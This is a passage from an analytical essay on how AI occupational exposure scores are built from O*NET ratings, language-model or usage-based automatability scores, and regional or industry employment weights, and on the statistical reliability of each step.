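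The samples are also too small to compare regions reliably. If 20 people fill in the work activities questionnaire, at least 30 states have no respondent, and the four census regions would have about five each. For samples of 15 to 25, the median 95% confidence interval on a five-point scale is ±0.6. With a quarter of the respondents, it would be about ±1.2, and two regions would have to differ by about 1.7 points to be distinguishable. Few real differences between regions are likely to be that large, so even the unpublished answers could not be used to determine whether clerks do the same work everywhere.

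### Falling response and more experts

Between 2001 and 2022, 68% of eligible workplaces took part in the O*NET survey, as did 63% of the workers selected within them. In 2020–2022, the rates were 39% and 48%. Multiplying the two rates suggests that roughly 43% of intended respondents ended up in the data over the whole period, compared with roughly 19% in 2020–2022.

A low response rate need not bias a survey. O*NET adjusts its weights for non-response, and its own analyses have found no sign of significant error from it. But weights can only correct for things O*NET knows about the people who didn't answer, such as their industry, location and size of employer. If the busiest clerks in otherwise similar offices are the ones who ignore the questionnaire, they will be under-represented even after weighting.

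To make up for the shortfall, O*NET has enlarged its samples of workplaces when funding allowed and made more use of occupation experts. Each expert has at least five years' experience as a worker, trainer or supervisor, including at least one year working in the occupation. O*NET finds them mainly through bodies such as professional associations. By the end of 2022 it had completed 553 occupations using experts, with an average of 27 for each occupation. Unlike ordinary workers, each expert fills in all three questionnaires.

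Experts are useful for rare and new occupations, where calling workplaces at random would take far too long. But they are not a random sample of the people who do the job, so O*NET leaves their answers unweighted. Members of a professional association may well be more senior or more specialised than their colleagues, which would skew the ratings towards the more demanding version of the occupation.

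### Agreement among the analysts

Analysts rate occupations from written information, and they may agree or disagree in two ways. The first is on the profile of an occupation, for example whether a bookkeeping clerk needs mathematics more than repairing. The second is on how occupations rank on one skill, for example whether clerks need more mathematics than electricians.

The standard measure for both is the intraclass correlation. It is near 0 when the differences between average ratings are mostly noise and 1 when the raters agree perfectly about the order and the distances. An analyst who marks everything one point too high does not lower it. Averaging over more analysts raises it, and if r is the reliability of a single analyst, the reliability of eight is

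R = 8r / (1 + 7r)

For profiles within an occupation, agreement is almost perfect. The median is 0.98 for the importance of abilities in the latest round, which covered 78 occupations. Burgoyne and Reeder (2024), in *O*NET Analyst Ratings of Occupational Skills*, report 0.97 for the importance of skills in a round of 101. For rankings of occupations on a single descriptor, the median is 0.93 for both families. Some descriptors do much worse:

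| Descriptor (importance) | One analyst | Average of eight | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.12 |
| Writing | 0.69 | 0.95 | 0.14 |
| Speaking | 0.62 | 0.93 | 0.13 |
| Time management | 0.41 | 0.85 | 0.13 |
| Near vision | 0.27 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| Selective attention | 0.17 | 0.62 | 0.13 |

Exposure comparisons depend on the rankings. To see why, split the importance of skill k in occupation o into two parts:

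w(o,k) = m(k) + d(o,k)

where m(k) is the skill's average importance across all occupations and d(o,k) is how far this occupation departs from it. Analysts can easily agree on m(k), since nearly every job needs active listening and hardly any needs installation. That agreement pushes up the figure for profiles. But m(k) is the same for every occupation, so everything that makes one occupation more exposed than another is in d(o,k), and the agreement on rankings measures how reliably the analysts judge it. Two analysts could both put writing far above repairing for clerks and for secretaries, and still disagree about which of the two needs more writing.

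Even by this more relevant standard, the analysts do well, and their remaining disagreements hardly affect an exposure score. For instance, the bookkeeping clerk's score of 0.71 was calculated from the importance ratings for mathematics, reading comprehension and speaking, which have standard errors of 0.13 or 0.14 on the five-point scale. If the errors are independent, the clerk's score has a standard error of about 0.007, which is small compared with the effects of changing the weighting method.

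The low figure for selective attention also looks worse than it is. Its standard error is about the same as that for repairing, so the analysts' averages are no less precise. The difference is that occupations vary less in selective attention. The published figures imply that its average ratings have a standard deviation of only about 0.2 across occupations, compared with about 0.8 for repairing. When occupations barely differ, they are hard to rank, but ranking them wrongly has little effect on the scores.

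### Can eight analysts be wrong together?

High agreement would be stronger evidence of accuracy if the analysts' judgements were more independent. All eight rate the occupation from information the programme supplies. If that information is out of date or describes only one version of the job, they will probably agree on the wrong answer.

When O*NET re-rates an occupation, the analysts see the previous average ratings. In the latest round, the typical standard deviation among the eight ratings of an ability was 0.35, which is what results if seven analysts choose the same number and the eighth is one point away. The earlier ratings probably account for some of this close agreement.

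Rounds with many new occupations partly test whether analysts agree when they have no earlier ratings to look at. A level rating gets a warning flag if its standard error is above 0.51, which means that the 95% confidence interval extends more than one point either side. In the 23rd round of skill ratings, 32 of 80 occupations were new and 0.86% of level ratings were flagged. In the 25th, 21 of 101 were new and 0.96% were flagged. None were flagged in the 24th. Burgoyne and Reeder suggest that the missing earlier ratings explain the difference. Still, less than 1% were flagged in either round, so analysts seem to agree fairly well even without earlier ratings. The greater worry is that they may be slow to notice when an occupation has changed.

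### The low-precision flag

Ratings from workers and experts have a different warning. According to O*NET's *Appendix 2. Item Rating Level Statistics*, an estimate has low precision if any of these is true:

- fewer than 10 people answered;
- everyone gave the same answer and fewer than 15 people answered;
- the relative standard error, which is the standard error divided by the estimate, is above 0.5.

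O*NET advises users to treat such estimates with caution and to consider leaving them out. It marks them row by row in its files but does not state alongside the rule what share of all estimates they make up. The third condition can seldom apply to importance ratings. A rating of 3 would need a standard error above 1.5, and its 95% confidence interval would then run past both ends of the scale. With 15 independent and equally weighted answers, an importance rating cannot meet the condition, because the relative standard error could not exceed 0.24 even if every respondent chose either 1 or 5. Only very unequal survey weights, or answers that cluster heavily by workplace, could push the relative standard error over the limit.

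Level ratings can meet the condition because their scale starts at 0, and dividing by a number close to 0 gives a large result. With 15 such answers, they can meet it only if the average level is below about 1.6, so the flag will mostly mark descriptors the occupation hardly uses, which have little weight in an exposure score.

The condition on sample size probably matters more for tasks, because workers rate a task's importance only if they consider it relevant to their job. If 45 people receive the list and a fifth of them consider a task relevant, nine will rate it, and O*NET will flag the result.

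A rating without a flag can still be quite imprecise. For 143 occupations surveyed through workplaces, O*NET reports how wide the 95% confidence intervals were when 15 to 25 people answered:

| Share of estimates with an interval no wider than this | Five-point scales | Seven-point scales |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | ±0.6 | ±0.9 |
| 75% | ±0.8 | ±1.2 |
| 90% | ±1.0 | ±1.6 |
| 95% | ±1.1 | ±1.8 |

The seven-point scales measure the level of knowledge and work activities. More than a quarter of the ratings on these scales would fail the stricter rule that O*NET applies to its analysts, as would between 5% and 10% of the ratings on five-point scales. An interval of ±0.6 in importance equals ±15 points on the website's scale from 0 to 100. If the ratings of the bookkeeping clerk's three skills had come from a survey of this typical precision, the standard error of the exposure score would rise from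 0.007 to about 0.017.

Workers are not necessarily worse raters than analysts, because part of the spread in their answers is real variation within the occupation. Eight analysts all judge the same description, while 20 clerks report on 20 different jobs. Averaging removes this variation from the rating, but the standard deviations that O*NET publishes partly reflect it. A large standard deviation is only weak evidence that the occupation code covers several kinds of work.

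### Criticisms of the questions themselves

Even precise ratings are of limited use if the survey questions are poor. The National Research Council's 2010 review and the sociologist Michael Handel's *The O*NET content model* (2016) examined the design of the ratings and between them criticised the examples on the level scales, the overlapping descriptors and the abstract wording, and warned that workers may overstate what their jobs demand.

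The examples meant to help raters each come from a particular setting, so someone rating a plumber's speaking has to decide whether explaining a blocked drain is more like showing tourists around or interviewing job applicants. They also may not be evenly spaced in difficulty, which is another reason to weight by importance rather than level.

The skill and ability descriptors overlap for literacy as well as arithmetic. O*NET rates reading comprehension and writing as skills, and written comprehension and written expression as abilities, so an index that combines the two families counts literacy twice. Even within one family, several similar descriptors can give a single trait more weight than the analyst intended. More precise ratings do not help, because the problem is the number of descriptors that cover the same trait.

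The evidence on abstract wording is mixed. Reliability is highest for concrete skills such as repairing and equipment maintenance and lowest for selective attention, which fits the criticism. But the standard errors show that analysts rate selective attention fairly consistently. Its reliability is low because they give nearly every occupation a similar rating. Perhaps nearly all jobs need about the same amount of it, or perhaps raters who are unsure what the term means settle on the middle of the scale. The reliability figures cannot distinguish these explanations.

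O*NET has analysts rate skills and abilities, which avoids inflated self-ratings where they are probably worst, because claims about abstract skills are hard to check. Workers still rate tasks, knowledge and work activities. If everyone exaggerated by the same percentage, exposure scores would not change, since they depend only on the proportions between weights. Exaggeration distorts the scores when workers inflate some parts of the job more than others, for example by overstating how much analysis they do relative to filing.

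O*NET's 2024 application introduced redesigned questionnaires with clearer instructions for the level scales. The knowledge and work activities questionnaires also present the scales' examples in a new way. In May 2026, O*NET reorganised its content model and simplified its terminology. These changes should make the questions easier to answer, but they do not make the steps on a level scale equal or remove the overlap between reading as a skill and reading as an ability.

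A larger change is the use of AI to produce ratings. *Using a Hybrid Artificial Intelligence-Expert Method to Develop Work Style Ratings* (Putka, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes how a language model, combined with expert judgement, rated 21 work styles for 891 occupations. The model worked from information already in O*NET, so any errors or outdated descriptions there could carry over into the ratings. Exposure indexes do not usually use work styles, but O*NET expects AI to help collect work context data in future. If AI also helped collect importance ratings, an index's weights and its AI-generated automatability scores might share the same mistakes.

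### How old are the ratings?

Meisenbacher, Nestorov and Norlander (2025), in *Extracting ONET Features from the NLx Corpus*, object that O*NET is updated infrequently and uses small survey samples. They instead extract tasks, skills and other features from 155 million online job advertisements, and publish monthly figures by occupation, state and industry for 2015 to 2025. Advertisements are more current and far more numerous than O*NET's survey responses, but they describe what employers ask of applicants, which may differ from what their staff do.

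The complaint that O*NET updates its ratings too rarely is fair. O*NET's *Office of Management and Budget Clearance* lists 2,561 updates to 881 occupations between April 2003 and August 2024. That is just under three per occupation, or one about every seven years. O*NET updated around 100 occupations a year for most of this period. The pace has picked up, and the August 2026 release includes new worker or expert data for 208 occupations.

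Even a newly updated occupation may combine ratings of different ages. In the August 2026 release, O*NET added or updated ratings of tasks for 205 occupations, work activities for 177, knowledge for 168, and skills and abilities for 157. The latest release therefore still contains many ratings that are several years old.

Differences in the age of O*NET ratings do limited harm when an analyst compares two counties in the same year, because both counties get the same rating for clerks, however old it is, but they matter more in comparisons over time. Suppose an analyst calculates a county's exposure from the skill ratings in the releases before and after August 2026, using the same automatability scores and employment figures. The 766 data-level occupations without new skill ratings will show no change, even if the work has changed. The other 157 may show several years of change at once. A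 county's exposure could seem to have changed quickly merely because O*NET had just updated the county's largest occupations.

Some of the change in a new rating may also be unrelated to the work. O*NET may have surveyed workers last time and experts this time, or it may have presented the level scale differently last time. Analysts who can see the previous averages may stay too close to them, which would hide real change. When O*NET adopted its 2019 list of occupations, it temporarily gave 53 of them data combined from one or more predecessors, so a later change in their ratings may only reflect the replacement of that temporary data.

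An analyst who wants to measure how changes in local employment have affected exposure can avoid these problems by using one O*NET release for all years. However, the comparison will then not capture any change in the work within occupations.

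## Does an occupation's automation score depend on who or what assigns it?

O*NET's ratings supply the weights in an occupation score but contain no estimate of what a machine could do, so the analyst has to get the automatability scores a(k) from another source. These scores can come from people's opinions, patents, language models, simulated work or records of AI use, and the choice of source can change an occupation's score much more than the errors in O*NET's ratings do.

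### Where the scores come from

The earlier indexes mostly relied on human judgment. Frey and Osborne used experts, and the AIOE uses gig workers' views on how AI applications relate to abilities. Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock (2018) also had crowd workers rate tasks against a rubric for "suitability for machine learning". All ratings of this kind are limited because few people know both the work and the technology well.

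Webb's patent measure matches the wording of AI patents to that of tasks, so it doesn't rely on anyone's judgment of what AI can do. But a patent shows only that somebody wanted to protect an invention, not that the invention works or that anyone has built it.

Since 2023 the dominant method has been to give a language model a rubric and have it rate every task in O*NET. This is cheap enough to cover some 18,000 tasks, and other researchers can repeat it. But the model rates each task from a one-sentence description, without attempting the task itself.

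Wan and colleagues argue that rubric ratings have no grounding in how well models carry out tasks, and simulate the work instead. A language model plays a worker who uses a chatbot for a task, and lists the steps, the time each would normally take and the time the chatbot saves. Someone who knows the job could check this reasoning and object to a particular step. The times still come from a language model, though, so the result is a more detailed judgement rather than a measurement.

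Finally, AI companies can count what people use their products for. Usage logs record behaviour instead of opinion, but each company's logs cover only its own customers.

### The halving rule

The rubric behind most of this work dates from 2023, when Eloundou, Manning and colleagues released *GPTs are GPTs*. It asks whether access to a language model would cut the time a task takes by at least half without lowering the quality. Human raters and GPT-4 each sorted O*NET's tasks into four classes:

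- E0: no, the model would not halve the time;
- E1: yes, using the model alone;
- E2: yes, but only with additional software built around the model;
- E3: yes, but only if the model can also work with images.

Analysts usually convert E0 to 0, E1 to 1, and E2 and E3 to 0.5. Suppose an occupation has 20 equally weighted tasks, of which seven are E0, five are E1 and eight are E2. Its score is (5 + 8 × 0.5) / 20 = 0.45. The score would be 0.25 if E2 tasks counted as 0 and 0.65 if they counted as 1.

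None of these figures measures the share of time saved. A task counts as unexposed if AI cuts the time it takes by 45%, while a 55% cut counts the same as near-instant completion. If all of an occupation's tasks fell just below the threshold, AI could save nearly half the working time and the occupation would still score zero.

The best-known result from the 2023 scores by Eloundou and colleagues was that 80% of American workers had at least 10% of their tasks exposed, and 19% had at least half. Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Exposure Scores*, trace how later studies used these scores, some as recently as 2026. They point out that the scores describe what a model could do in early 2023, and that later studies often left out the limitations Eloundou and colleagues had named.

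### The same rubric with newer models

If the rubric measures exposure reliably, it shouldn't matter much which competent model applies it. Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) tested this in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?* by giving the rubric and the O*NET tasks to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 and comparing the results with GPT-4's original ratings. According to Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, the task descriptions and data processing were also the same, so only the rater changed.

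Mean exposure was 0.14 with one model and 0.51 with another, a 3.6-fold difference. The newer models agreed on between 57% and 73% of task labels. As a rough baseline, two raters who assigned labels at random, in the same proportions as GPT-4 did in 2023, would agree on about 39% of tasks. The lowest agreement, 57%, is therefore only about three tenths of the way from chance to full agreement.

The share of occupations counted as "high risk" varied even more, from 3% with one model to 51% with another. An occupation is counted when its score is above a threshold, so a modest shift in every score can reclassify many occupations. Claude 4.5 rated accountants as highly exposed, but Gemini 2.5 ranked them much lower, and scores for advertising managers and chief executives also differed between models.

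Much of the 3.6-fold spread probably comes from differences in how models separate E1 from E2. In IZA World of Labor's *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (2026), Yin describes the range of 14% to 51% as "high direct exposure", and E1 measures direct exposure. The article applies the range to occupations, but the ratio between its ends matches the 3.6-fold figure for mean exposure. The lower end of the range is close to the 13.5% of tasks that GPT-4 labeled E1 in 2023. Claude 4.5 gave the E1 label to most tasks that other models classified as software-dependent.

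If this is right, the models' scores differ mainly because of what each counts as "the model alone", and less because of how each rates AI's abilities. What counts has also changed since 2023. Chatbots now search the web and handle files, so a task that once needed extra software may no longer need it. The spread is therefore less worrying as a sign of bad judgement, but an analyst also cannot rerun the old rubric with a new model and treat the difference in scores as progress in AI.

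### What a change of sign shows

Yin and colleagues then used the scores, as is usual, to estimate whether employment has changed differently where exposure is high. In data on individuals, the size of the estimate varied 2.4-fold depending on which model assigned the scores. In county data, the estimate ranged from negative and statistically significant to positive and insignificant.

The change of sign is more serious than the spread in levels, for a reason that takes a line of algebra. In a simple regression of an outcome y on exposure x, the slope is

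b = Cov(x, y) / Var(x)

Suppose a second model's scores equal c + d·x, where x is the first model's score and d is positive. The covariance is then d times as large and the variance d² times as large, so the slope changes from b to b / d. Rating every occupation higher by the same amount therefore doesn't affect the slope, and spreading the ratings more widely moves it closer to zero without changing its sign. The same holds for counties, because each county's employment shares sum to one, so a county whose exposure was X now has an exposure of c + d·X.

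So the models' scores must differ in how they rank occupations by exposure, or at least in the size of the gaps between them. Different gaps alone can change the sign of the slope. Suppose employment in three occupations grew by 0%, 3% and 1%. If one model scores them 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, the slope is about 1.3 percentage points of growth per unit of exposure. If another scores them 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, the ranking is the same, but the slope is about −0.3.

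The two models may not contradict each other in the county result, however, because an insignificant positive estimate is often compatible with a small negative effect. Yin's article for IZA World of Labor describes the second estimate as a prediction of employment gains, which is stronger than the statistics justify. The result does show that a researcher using only one of the models could have reported a finding that the other would not have supported.

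### How closely do the models agree on the order?

Yin told Northwestern University that the models' rankings "barely correlate with each other". A later paper of which she is a co-author points the other way. Ogut and Yin (2026), in *Partial Identification with Multiple Nonlinear Measurements of a Latent Regressor*, compared ratings by the same four models, together with the AIOE and Webb's patent measure, across 682 occupations:

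| Pair of measures | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Two language models with the same rubric | 0.88 to 0.93 |
| A language model and the AIOE | 0.82 to 0.88 |
| A language model and Webb's patent measure | 0.06 to 0.10 |
| The AIOE and Webb's patent measure | 0.03 |

The language models rank occupations in broadly the same order, at least in these data. Her remark may refer to a narrower comparison, such as direct exposure alone.

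Models' occupation scores can correlate highly even when their task labels agree poorly. If one model regularly labels tasks E1 where another labels them E2, the two will disagree on thousands of labels but rank occupations similarly. Ogut and Yin estimated each model's labeling tendencies from the pattern of agreement among all four. Claude 4.5 tends to raise E2 tasks to E1, while Gemini 2.5 lowers about 35% of them to E0. Averaging over an occupation's tasks also cancels some of the less systematic differences.

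Nor does a correlation of 0.9 rule out a change of sign. If two scores have a correlation of ρ, and the first has a correlation of r with some outcome, then the second is certain to have the same sign only if

r² > 1 − ρ²

With ρ = 0.9, r has to exceed 0.44. Few outcomes correlate that strongly with exposure, since employment depends on many other things. Two scores may therefore give different estimates of a weak effect even if they describe occupations almost identically.

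Scores from different language models produced similar results in Ogut and Yin's regressions, which used data on 8.9 million people. Exposure one standard deviation higher was associated with employment 0.20 to 0.26 percentage points lower after 2022, depending on the model. The corresponding estimate was −0.22 with the AIOE and an insignificant +0.02 with Webb's patent-based measure. Ogut and Yin do not interpret these figures as the effect of AI, because the combined estimate loses its significance when they leave out 2020 and 2021. But the comparison suggests that, for individuals, the choice of language model matters less than the choice between a language model and patents.

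A more structured rubric may also help. In *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026) had three newer models rate how feasible it would be to train an AI on each task by reinforcement learning, meaning repeated attempts with feedback. Tasks that a model judged to require a body scored zero. The models rated the rest from 1 to 10 on eight dimensions, such as whether anyone can verify the result. Gemini 3.8 Flash's occupation scores correlated at 0.97 with those of both GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM-5.3, and the averages were also close, at 29, 29 and 33 out of 100.

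It is hard to know how much of this improvement comes from the rubric. The models are newer, the question is different, and about 44% of tasks score zero at the first step, which raises the correlation. Still, similar results from another project make the improvement less likely to be a fluke. *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title* (2026) applied fourteen models to Chinese job advertisements and reported an intraclass correlation of 0.81 for a single model's ratings of exposure to language models. This version of the statistic penalises a model for rating everything too high, so the fourteen evidently agreed on the level of the ratings as well as their order.

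### Disagreement between kinds of index

Scores from different language models agree with each other more than exposure indexes in general do. According to Lund and colleagues, Frank and colleagues (2025) compared a decade of exposure scores and found that they were weakly and sometimes negatively correlated. No single score predicted unemployment risk well. A weighted combination of five indexes did better, explaining 29.8% of the variation between occupations on its own. Adding it to education, skills and region raised the share of variation explained by 18 percentage points, to 75.5%.

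Frank and colleagues conclude that research based on one score will misrepresent AI's effects. The case for combining scores is good for predicting unemployment but weaker for measuring exposure, because the combination gives more weight to the scores that best predict unemployment. An index may predict unemployment well because it picks up trade, recessions or seasonal work, so its success wouldn't show that a machine can do an occupation's tasks.

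Much of the disagreement between indexes also disappears when they cover the same technology. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) separates automation by kind, so each kind can be compared with an index that covers it. Its measure of overall exposure has a correlation of only 0.22 with the GPT-4 scores of Eloundou and colleagues, but the correlation is 0.78 for the share that resembles work for foundation models (large general-purpose AI models). The correlation with the AIOE rises from 0.10 to 0.61 when the *Atlas* counts only the share that involves AI. The correlation with Webb's separate robotics score rises from 0.05 to 0.72 when it counts only the share that involves physical work.

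A near-zero correlation between patent-based scores and language-model ratings therefore doesn't mean that one of them is badly wrong. Ogut and Yin treat Webb's patent measure as a separate concept and leave it out of their combined score. That seems right, because an average of a patent index and a language-model index would measure neither concept.

### Exposure to AI, or just desk work?

Exposure indexes may agree because they reflect how cognitive or manual an occupation is, rather than because they measure the same effect of AI. *Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?* (Rai, 2026) compares scores for 773 occupations with simple indexes of cognitive and manual content, neither of which uses any information on AI. The AIOE correlates at 0.85 with the cognitive index and −0.91 with the manual one. The GPT-4 scores of Eloundou and colleagues correlate at 0.70 and −0.83 respectively,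 while Webb's measure correlates at only 0.13 with the cognitive index.

Ogut and Yin found much the same with a different method. They extracted the single dimension that best summarises 232 O*NET variables. It runs from manual dexterity and strength to reading and computer use, and its rank correlation with their combined exposure score is 0.87.

Exposure scores should rise somewhat with reading and writing, because language models work with language. But exposure is hard to distinguish from other features of desk work, such as higher pay and the option of working from home. Rai shows that more exposed occupations pay better overall, but that among occupations with similar cognitive content, the more exposed ones pay less on both indexes. A study that links exposure to wages without adjusting for cognitive content may only show that office jobs pay more.

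Cognitive content accounts for about 72% of the variation in the AIOE and 49% in the GPT-4 scores, based on the squared correlations. The rest could be noise or real information about AI, and finding out which requires evidence that doesn't come from the raters.

### Can records of AI use settle the matter?

The obvious evidence is what people use AI for. Massenkoff and McCrory's measure of "observed exposure", which Anthropic (2026) published in March, combines O*NET's task list, records of Claude use and the ratings of Eloundou and colleagues. For each task k, the score is

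r(k) = [at least 100 uses] × [Eloundou score of at least 0.5] × (0.5 + 0.5 × automated share)

Each square bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The automated share is the fraction of usage in which Claude does the task instead of helping the user do it. A feasible task with enough usage and an automated share of 40% scores 0.7, but the same task with 99 uses scores 0. Massenkoff and McCrory then average the scores of each occupation's tasks, weighting each task by Claude's estimate of how long it takes.

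Observed exposure is a problematic test of the 2023 ratings because it partly depends on them. If GPT-4 labelled a task E0 (no exposure) in 2023, the task's observed exposure is zero however often people use Claude for it. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) argues that such a hybrid score cannot be independent evidence of adoption. The score is a sensible description of which feasible tasks people actually use AI for, but it agrees with the 2023 ratings partly because it is built from them.

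Claude's users also differ from the workforce. *Who Uses AI?* (Yin and Ogut, 2026) reports that computer and mathematical occupations account for 32% of consumer conversations with Claude and 52% of business use, but only 3.4% of American employment. Food preparation workers make up 8.8% of employment but 0.7% of conversations. When Yin and Ogut rebuilt the exposure score with business data instead of consumer data, keeping the company, rubric and regression the same, the estimated relationship between exposure and employment changed sign.

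Yin and Ogut also reweighted the scores to match the workforce. This shrank the employment estimate by 93% for Claude and by 42% for Microsoft's Copilot, whose users are more like workers in general. Massenkoff and McCrory had reported that occupations with higher observed exposure have weaker official job projections, and reweighting reduced that association by 45%. The correction may go too far. Programmers may be over-represented partly because AI is so useful for programming, in which case dividing by their over-representation removes some of the exposure that the score should capture. Yin and Ogut reasonably treat the original and reweighted estimates as the two ends of a range.

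With those reservations, ratings adjusted to match Claude usage fit observed use slightly better than the 2023 ratings do. Mouchel and colleagues gave seven open-weight models (models that anyone can download) recent news and research about each task, along with details of the working conditions, and had them rate it. They then weighted the models to bring the combined scores closer to Claude usage. Across 756 occupations, the combined scores have a correlation of 0.686 with observed exposure, compared with 0.640 for the 2023 ratings. This improvement is statistically significant, but the rank correlation barely changes, at 0.702 compared with 0.701. Without the fitting to Claude data, the correlation is 0.662, which is not statistically distinguishable from that of the 2023 ratings.

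The comparison is more informative among tasks that GPT-4 had already rated as feasible, because they have all passed the filter and the circularity no longer matters. Mouchel and colleagues calculated how often a task with Claude usage outranks one without, where guessing would give 50%. The figure was 54% for the 2023 ratings and between 64% and 67% for the different versions of the new index. So the older scores separate desk work from physical work fairly well, but are a poor guide to which desk work people bring to an AI. The newer scores are a better guide, though still a limited one.

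The revisions are large for individual occupations, even though the old and new scores have an overall correlation of 0.85. The score drops from 0.96 to 0.21 for court reporters and from 0.48 to 0.05 for general paediatricians, while it rises from 0.53 to 0.86 for paralegals.

Surveys of workers avoid both the filter and the skewed customer base. In Ogut and Yin's data, the combined exposure score has a rank correlation of only 0.28 with the share of workers who report using AI, across 333 occupations. Surveys rarely have many respondents in each detailed occupation, which lowers the correlation, and an employer may not have adopted a tool that would work well. Even so, the higher correlation of 0.64 with Claude data suggests that the two agree partly because they share ingredients.

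Estimates from simulated work have the same problem. Wan and colleagues found that 79% of the tasks with large simulated time savings have low Claude usage, and they take this as a sign that use lags behind potential. They may well be right, but Anthropic's January 2026 data show any usage for only 17% of tasks. Because low usage is normal, the comparison cannot distinguish slow adoption from inflated estimates. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research* notes more generally that nobody can yet check exposure predictions against outcomes, so nobody knows which scores are correct.

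### Do low-exposure jobs and broad groups fare better?

A defender of exposure scores could accept that raters disagree but argue that they do so about only a minority of jobs. On this view, all raters agree that roofers are less exposed than clerks, and their differences average out over large groups of occupations.

Raters agree reasonably well about low-exposure work. The three models used by Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink agreed on whether a task requires a body for 94% to 95% of tasks, and all three ranked construction as the least exposed. Lund and colleagues report that disagreement in Yin and colleagues' data is greatest for supervisors and for jobs that mix mental and physical work. Ratings are stable for both purely physical and purely linguistic work, so agreement seems to depend on how mixed a job is rather than how low it scores.

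This agreement covers only language models and similar software. Stonemasons and dishwashers score zero on the reinforcement-learning index because it deliberately excludes robots. A regional planner can't infer from those zeros that these jobs are safe from automation in general.

Averaging scores over broad occupational groups can make the order of the groups consistent between raters without making the level of their scores consistent. Averaging removes errors that differ from one occupation to the next, but a model that rates every occupation higher than other models do will also give a higher average. Yin and colleagues found the 3.6-fold spread for the whole economy, which is the broadest possible group. Mouchel and colleagues' fitted index is likewise below the 2023 ratings in 20 of 22 major occupational groups.

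Even the ranking of occupations is reliable only where the gaps between scores are wide. Computer work scores far above construction with every language model that Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink tried. But the 2023 ratings put legal occupations (0.49) slightly below business and financial ones (0.52), while the fitted index puts them above (0.60 against 0.55). Counties are also broad groups, and most differ from each other much less than programmers differ from builders, which may be why an estimate based on counties could change sign depending on the language model used.

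## How does an occupation score become a figure for an industry or a region?

A region's exposure is the average occupation score of its workers, R(r) = Σ s(r,o) · E(o), where s(r,o) is occupation o's share of local employment. Suppose that two counties employ only clerks, nurses and builders:

| | Clerks | Nurses | Builders | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation score | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | |
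| Share of workers in county X | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.41 |
| Share of workers in county Y | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.31 |

County X's figure is (0.5 × 0.6) + (0.3 × 0.3) + (0.2 × 0.1) = 0.41. County Y has fewer clerks and more builders, so its figure is 0.10 lower.

Published figures come from the same arithmetic with several hundred occupations. Digital Planet's *Will Wired Belts Become the New Rust Belts?*, a Tufts University study, gives the example of the Abilene, Texas, metropolitan area. Abilene has 50 chief executives with a score of 0.63, and 50 × 0.63 = 31.5. Adding the products for all occupations gives 31,890.5, and dividing by 63,940 workers gives an exposure of 0.50. Brookings, a Washington think tank, also weights occupation scores by each county's employment, using scores based on records of Claude use.

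For an industry i, the analyst uses the share of the industry's workers in each occupation instead:

I(i) = Σ s(i,o) · E(o)

Felten and colleagues used the AIOE to score industries at the four-digit level of the North American Industry Classification System (NAICS). Securities and investment firms scored highest and support services for crop production lowest. An industry's score depends partly on how the employment data define the industry. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) groups most government workplaces by owner in its employer survey, so clerks at a city-owned waterworks count towards local government, while those at a private one count towards utilities.

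### Jobs or wages?

An analyst can weight each occupation by its total pay instead of its number of jobs. If W(r,o) is the average wage, the figure becomes

R(r) = Σ s(r,o) · W(r,o) · E(o) / Σ s(r,o) · W(r,o)

Weighting by invented wages of $45,000 for clerks, $90,000 for nurses and $60,000 for builders lowers county X's exposure from 0.41 to 0.37 and county Y's from 0.31 to 0.29, so the gap shrinks from 0.10 to 0.08. Both figures fall because clerks, the most exposed occupation, are also the lowest paid. Across the American economy, wage weights probably raise exposure, since Rai found that more exposed occupations pay better overall.

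Weighting by wages instead of jobs can change the result substantially. Chopra and colleagues, who weight by wages, put the exposure of technology occupations at 2.2% of the country's wage value. These occupations employ 1.9 million of the 151 million workers in the model, so with job weights they could add at most 1.3 percentage points to national exposure, even if AI could do all their work.

Job weights are better for estimating how many workers a technology might affect, and wage weights are better for estimating how much payroll it might affect. Chopra and colleagues say that wage weighting allows consistent comparison across occupations, but it complicates comparison across regions. If everyone in county X earned 20% more, its exposure would not change, because each occupation's share of payroll would stay the same. But if only the county's nurses earned more, $120,000 instead of $90,000,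 its exposure would drop from 0.371 to 0.362 even though nobody's work had changed. Using national wages would avoid this problem, but the result would no longer describe local payroll.

Payroll estimates based on official wage data also leave out overtime, benefits and many bonuses. For most occupations, BLS calculates the annual wage by multiplying the hourly wage by 2,080 hours, a full-time year. Multiplying jobs by annual wages therefore overstates the payroll of occupations with many part-time workers. Job weights have a similar flaw because they count a part-time job the same as a full-time one.

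### Matching scores to employment figures

O*NET's occupations are slightly more detailed than the six-digit SOC codes used in employment data, so analysts have to average the scores of some occupations. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* reduces 911 detailed occupations to 786 codes this way, giving each specialty within a code equal weight because there are no employment figures for the specialties.

Suppose an SOC code contains two specialties with exposure scores of 0.8 and 0.2. Equal weights give the code a score of 0.5, but if nine in ten workers nationally are in the more exposed specialty, the correct national score is 0.74. In a county where all of the code's workers are in the other specialty, the correct score is 0.2. Employment counts by SOC code can't correct these errors, because they don't separate the two specialties.

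Scores built on an older version of the SOC also need a crosswalk. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* converted the AIOE from 2010 to 2018 codes, averaging the scores where several old codes map to one new code. After all its joins, it had 754 occupations, which cover 92.0% of the jobs in the national employer survey.

The remaining workers need some treatment too. Digital Planet removes occupations without a score from both the sum and the total employment of each place. This amounts to assuming that the missing workers are as exposed as the average of everyone else there. If a share m of workers is missing and their true average score is M, the published figure is too high by

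m · (R − M)

If 8% of a county's workers are in unscored occupations, and their true average score is 0.2 below that of the other workers, leaving them out overstates the county's score by 0.016. This error cancels in a comparison of two counties only if it is the same in both, which is unlikely if one of them depends on an unscored occupation.

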